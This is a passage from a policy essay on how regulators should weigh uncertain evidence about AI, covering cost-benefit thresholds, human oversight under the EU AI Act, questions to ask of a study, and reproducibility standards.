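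Serious harm can also justify acting before the evidence is strong. Acting early can produce useless or harmful rules, but waiting can leave people unprotected. The Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma". A significance level of 5% doesn't resolve it because that threshold doesn't depend on how much harm either mistake would do. Suppose a fraud warning in banking apps costs €1 million and would prevent €20 million of losses if it works. It is worth introducing if the chance it works is above 5%, and a trial with a p-value of 0.20 could easily leave the chance higher than that. If the warning cost €15 million, the chance would have to be above 75%. Even a significant result might not be enough then, since only half of the significant findings were true in the earlier example of a field with 20% power.

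This argument is sound, but it applies to the harm safeguards do as well as the harm they prevent. An overseer who rarely catches errors may give a company an excuse to use a worse AI system. In a policy brief on the draft AI Act, Walter (2023) cited an online experiment in which people failed to spot and improve incorrect results. He concluded that lawmakers should rely on human oversight only where it has been proved to prevent harm in the case at hand. He also wrote that the draft did not consider human error, but the draft already mentioned automation bias.

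Walter's standard is too strict as a general rule. If nobody has tested oversight for a particular use, his standard could leave the AI to decide alone, which may be worse. It makes more sense to ask for stronger evidence for rules that are more expensive or harder to reverse. The delay to Article 14 gives the Commission about a year to test cheap measures for overseers before the first duties apply.

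### What to ask of a study

An official who wants to rely on a study can learn a lot from a few questions:

- What did the researchers compare the result with, and is that what would happen without the rule?
- Did they assign people to the groups at random, or did the groups already differ?
- Would the rule still make sense if the true effect were at either end of the confidence interval?
- How many conditions and outcomes did they test, and what did they find in the others?
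- If they found no difference, could the study have detected one large enough to matter?
- How similar were the participants, tasks and stakes to those that the rule covers?
- Did the researchers record their plan in advance, and has anyone else checked or repeated the result?

Even when the evidence is uncertain, it is useful to ask whether a policy would be justified at both ends of the confidence interval. If the decline in the colonoscopy study was real and AI caused it, the interval runs from about one extra patient with an undetected adenoma per 60 examinations to about one per 10. Requiring doctors to do some examinations without AI to keep in practice might be worthwhile at both ends, if the drawbacks are small. A ban on the AI would be hard to justify at either end without also counting the adenomas it helps doctors find.

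### Reproducibility as a condition

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, want governments to demand higher standards from AI research and to treat reproducibility as a core tool of governance. They recommend preregistering studies, increasing statistical power and publishing negative results. They worry that companies can use unreliable research to influence regulation. Their proposals are mainly about experiments on AI systems, where a larger sample takes more computing time. Preregistration and publishing negative results are just as useful in experiments on people, but larger samples are much harder to get.

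Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams take their main example of a policy error from economics. In 2010, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper that linked high public debt to slow growth, and supporters of spending cuts used it to make their case. Other researchers later found missing data and errors in the calculations. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams also mention an argument that the paper helped justify a 2012 European treaty that limits public debt to 60% of national income. But the 60% limit dates from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, so the paper cannot be its source.

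A government that required reproducible evidence would first have to define "reproducible". Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams use the word to mean that an independent team reaches the same finding with different methods or data. Iarygina and colleagues use it to mean recomputing results from the original data, which takes far less work. Even this easier standard would exclude most current research on people and AI, since few papers share their analysis code. A company that opposed a rule could also delay it by demanding one replication after another.

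The condition for using a finding in policy would do less damage if it varied with the stakes. Before a government cites an experiment in support of a rule, someone outside the research team could recompute the results, which takes days rather than years. This is already possible for the Joint Research Centre's experiment. If an expensive rule depends on one finding, the government could also pay for an independent replication and schedule a review of the rule for when the results arrive.
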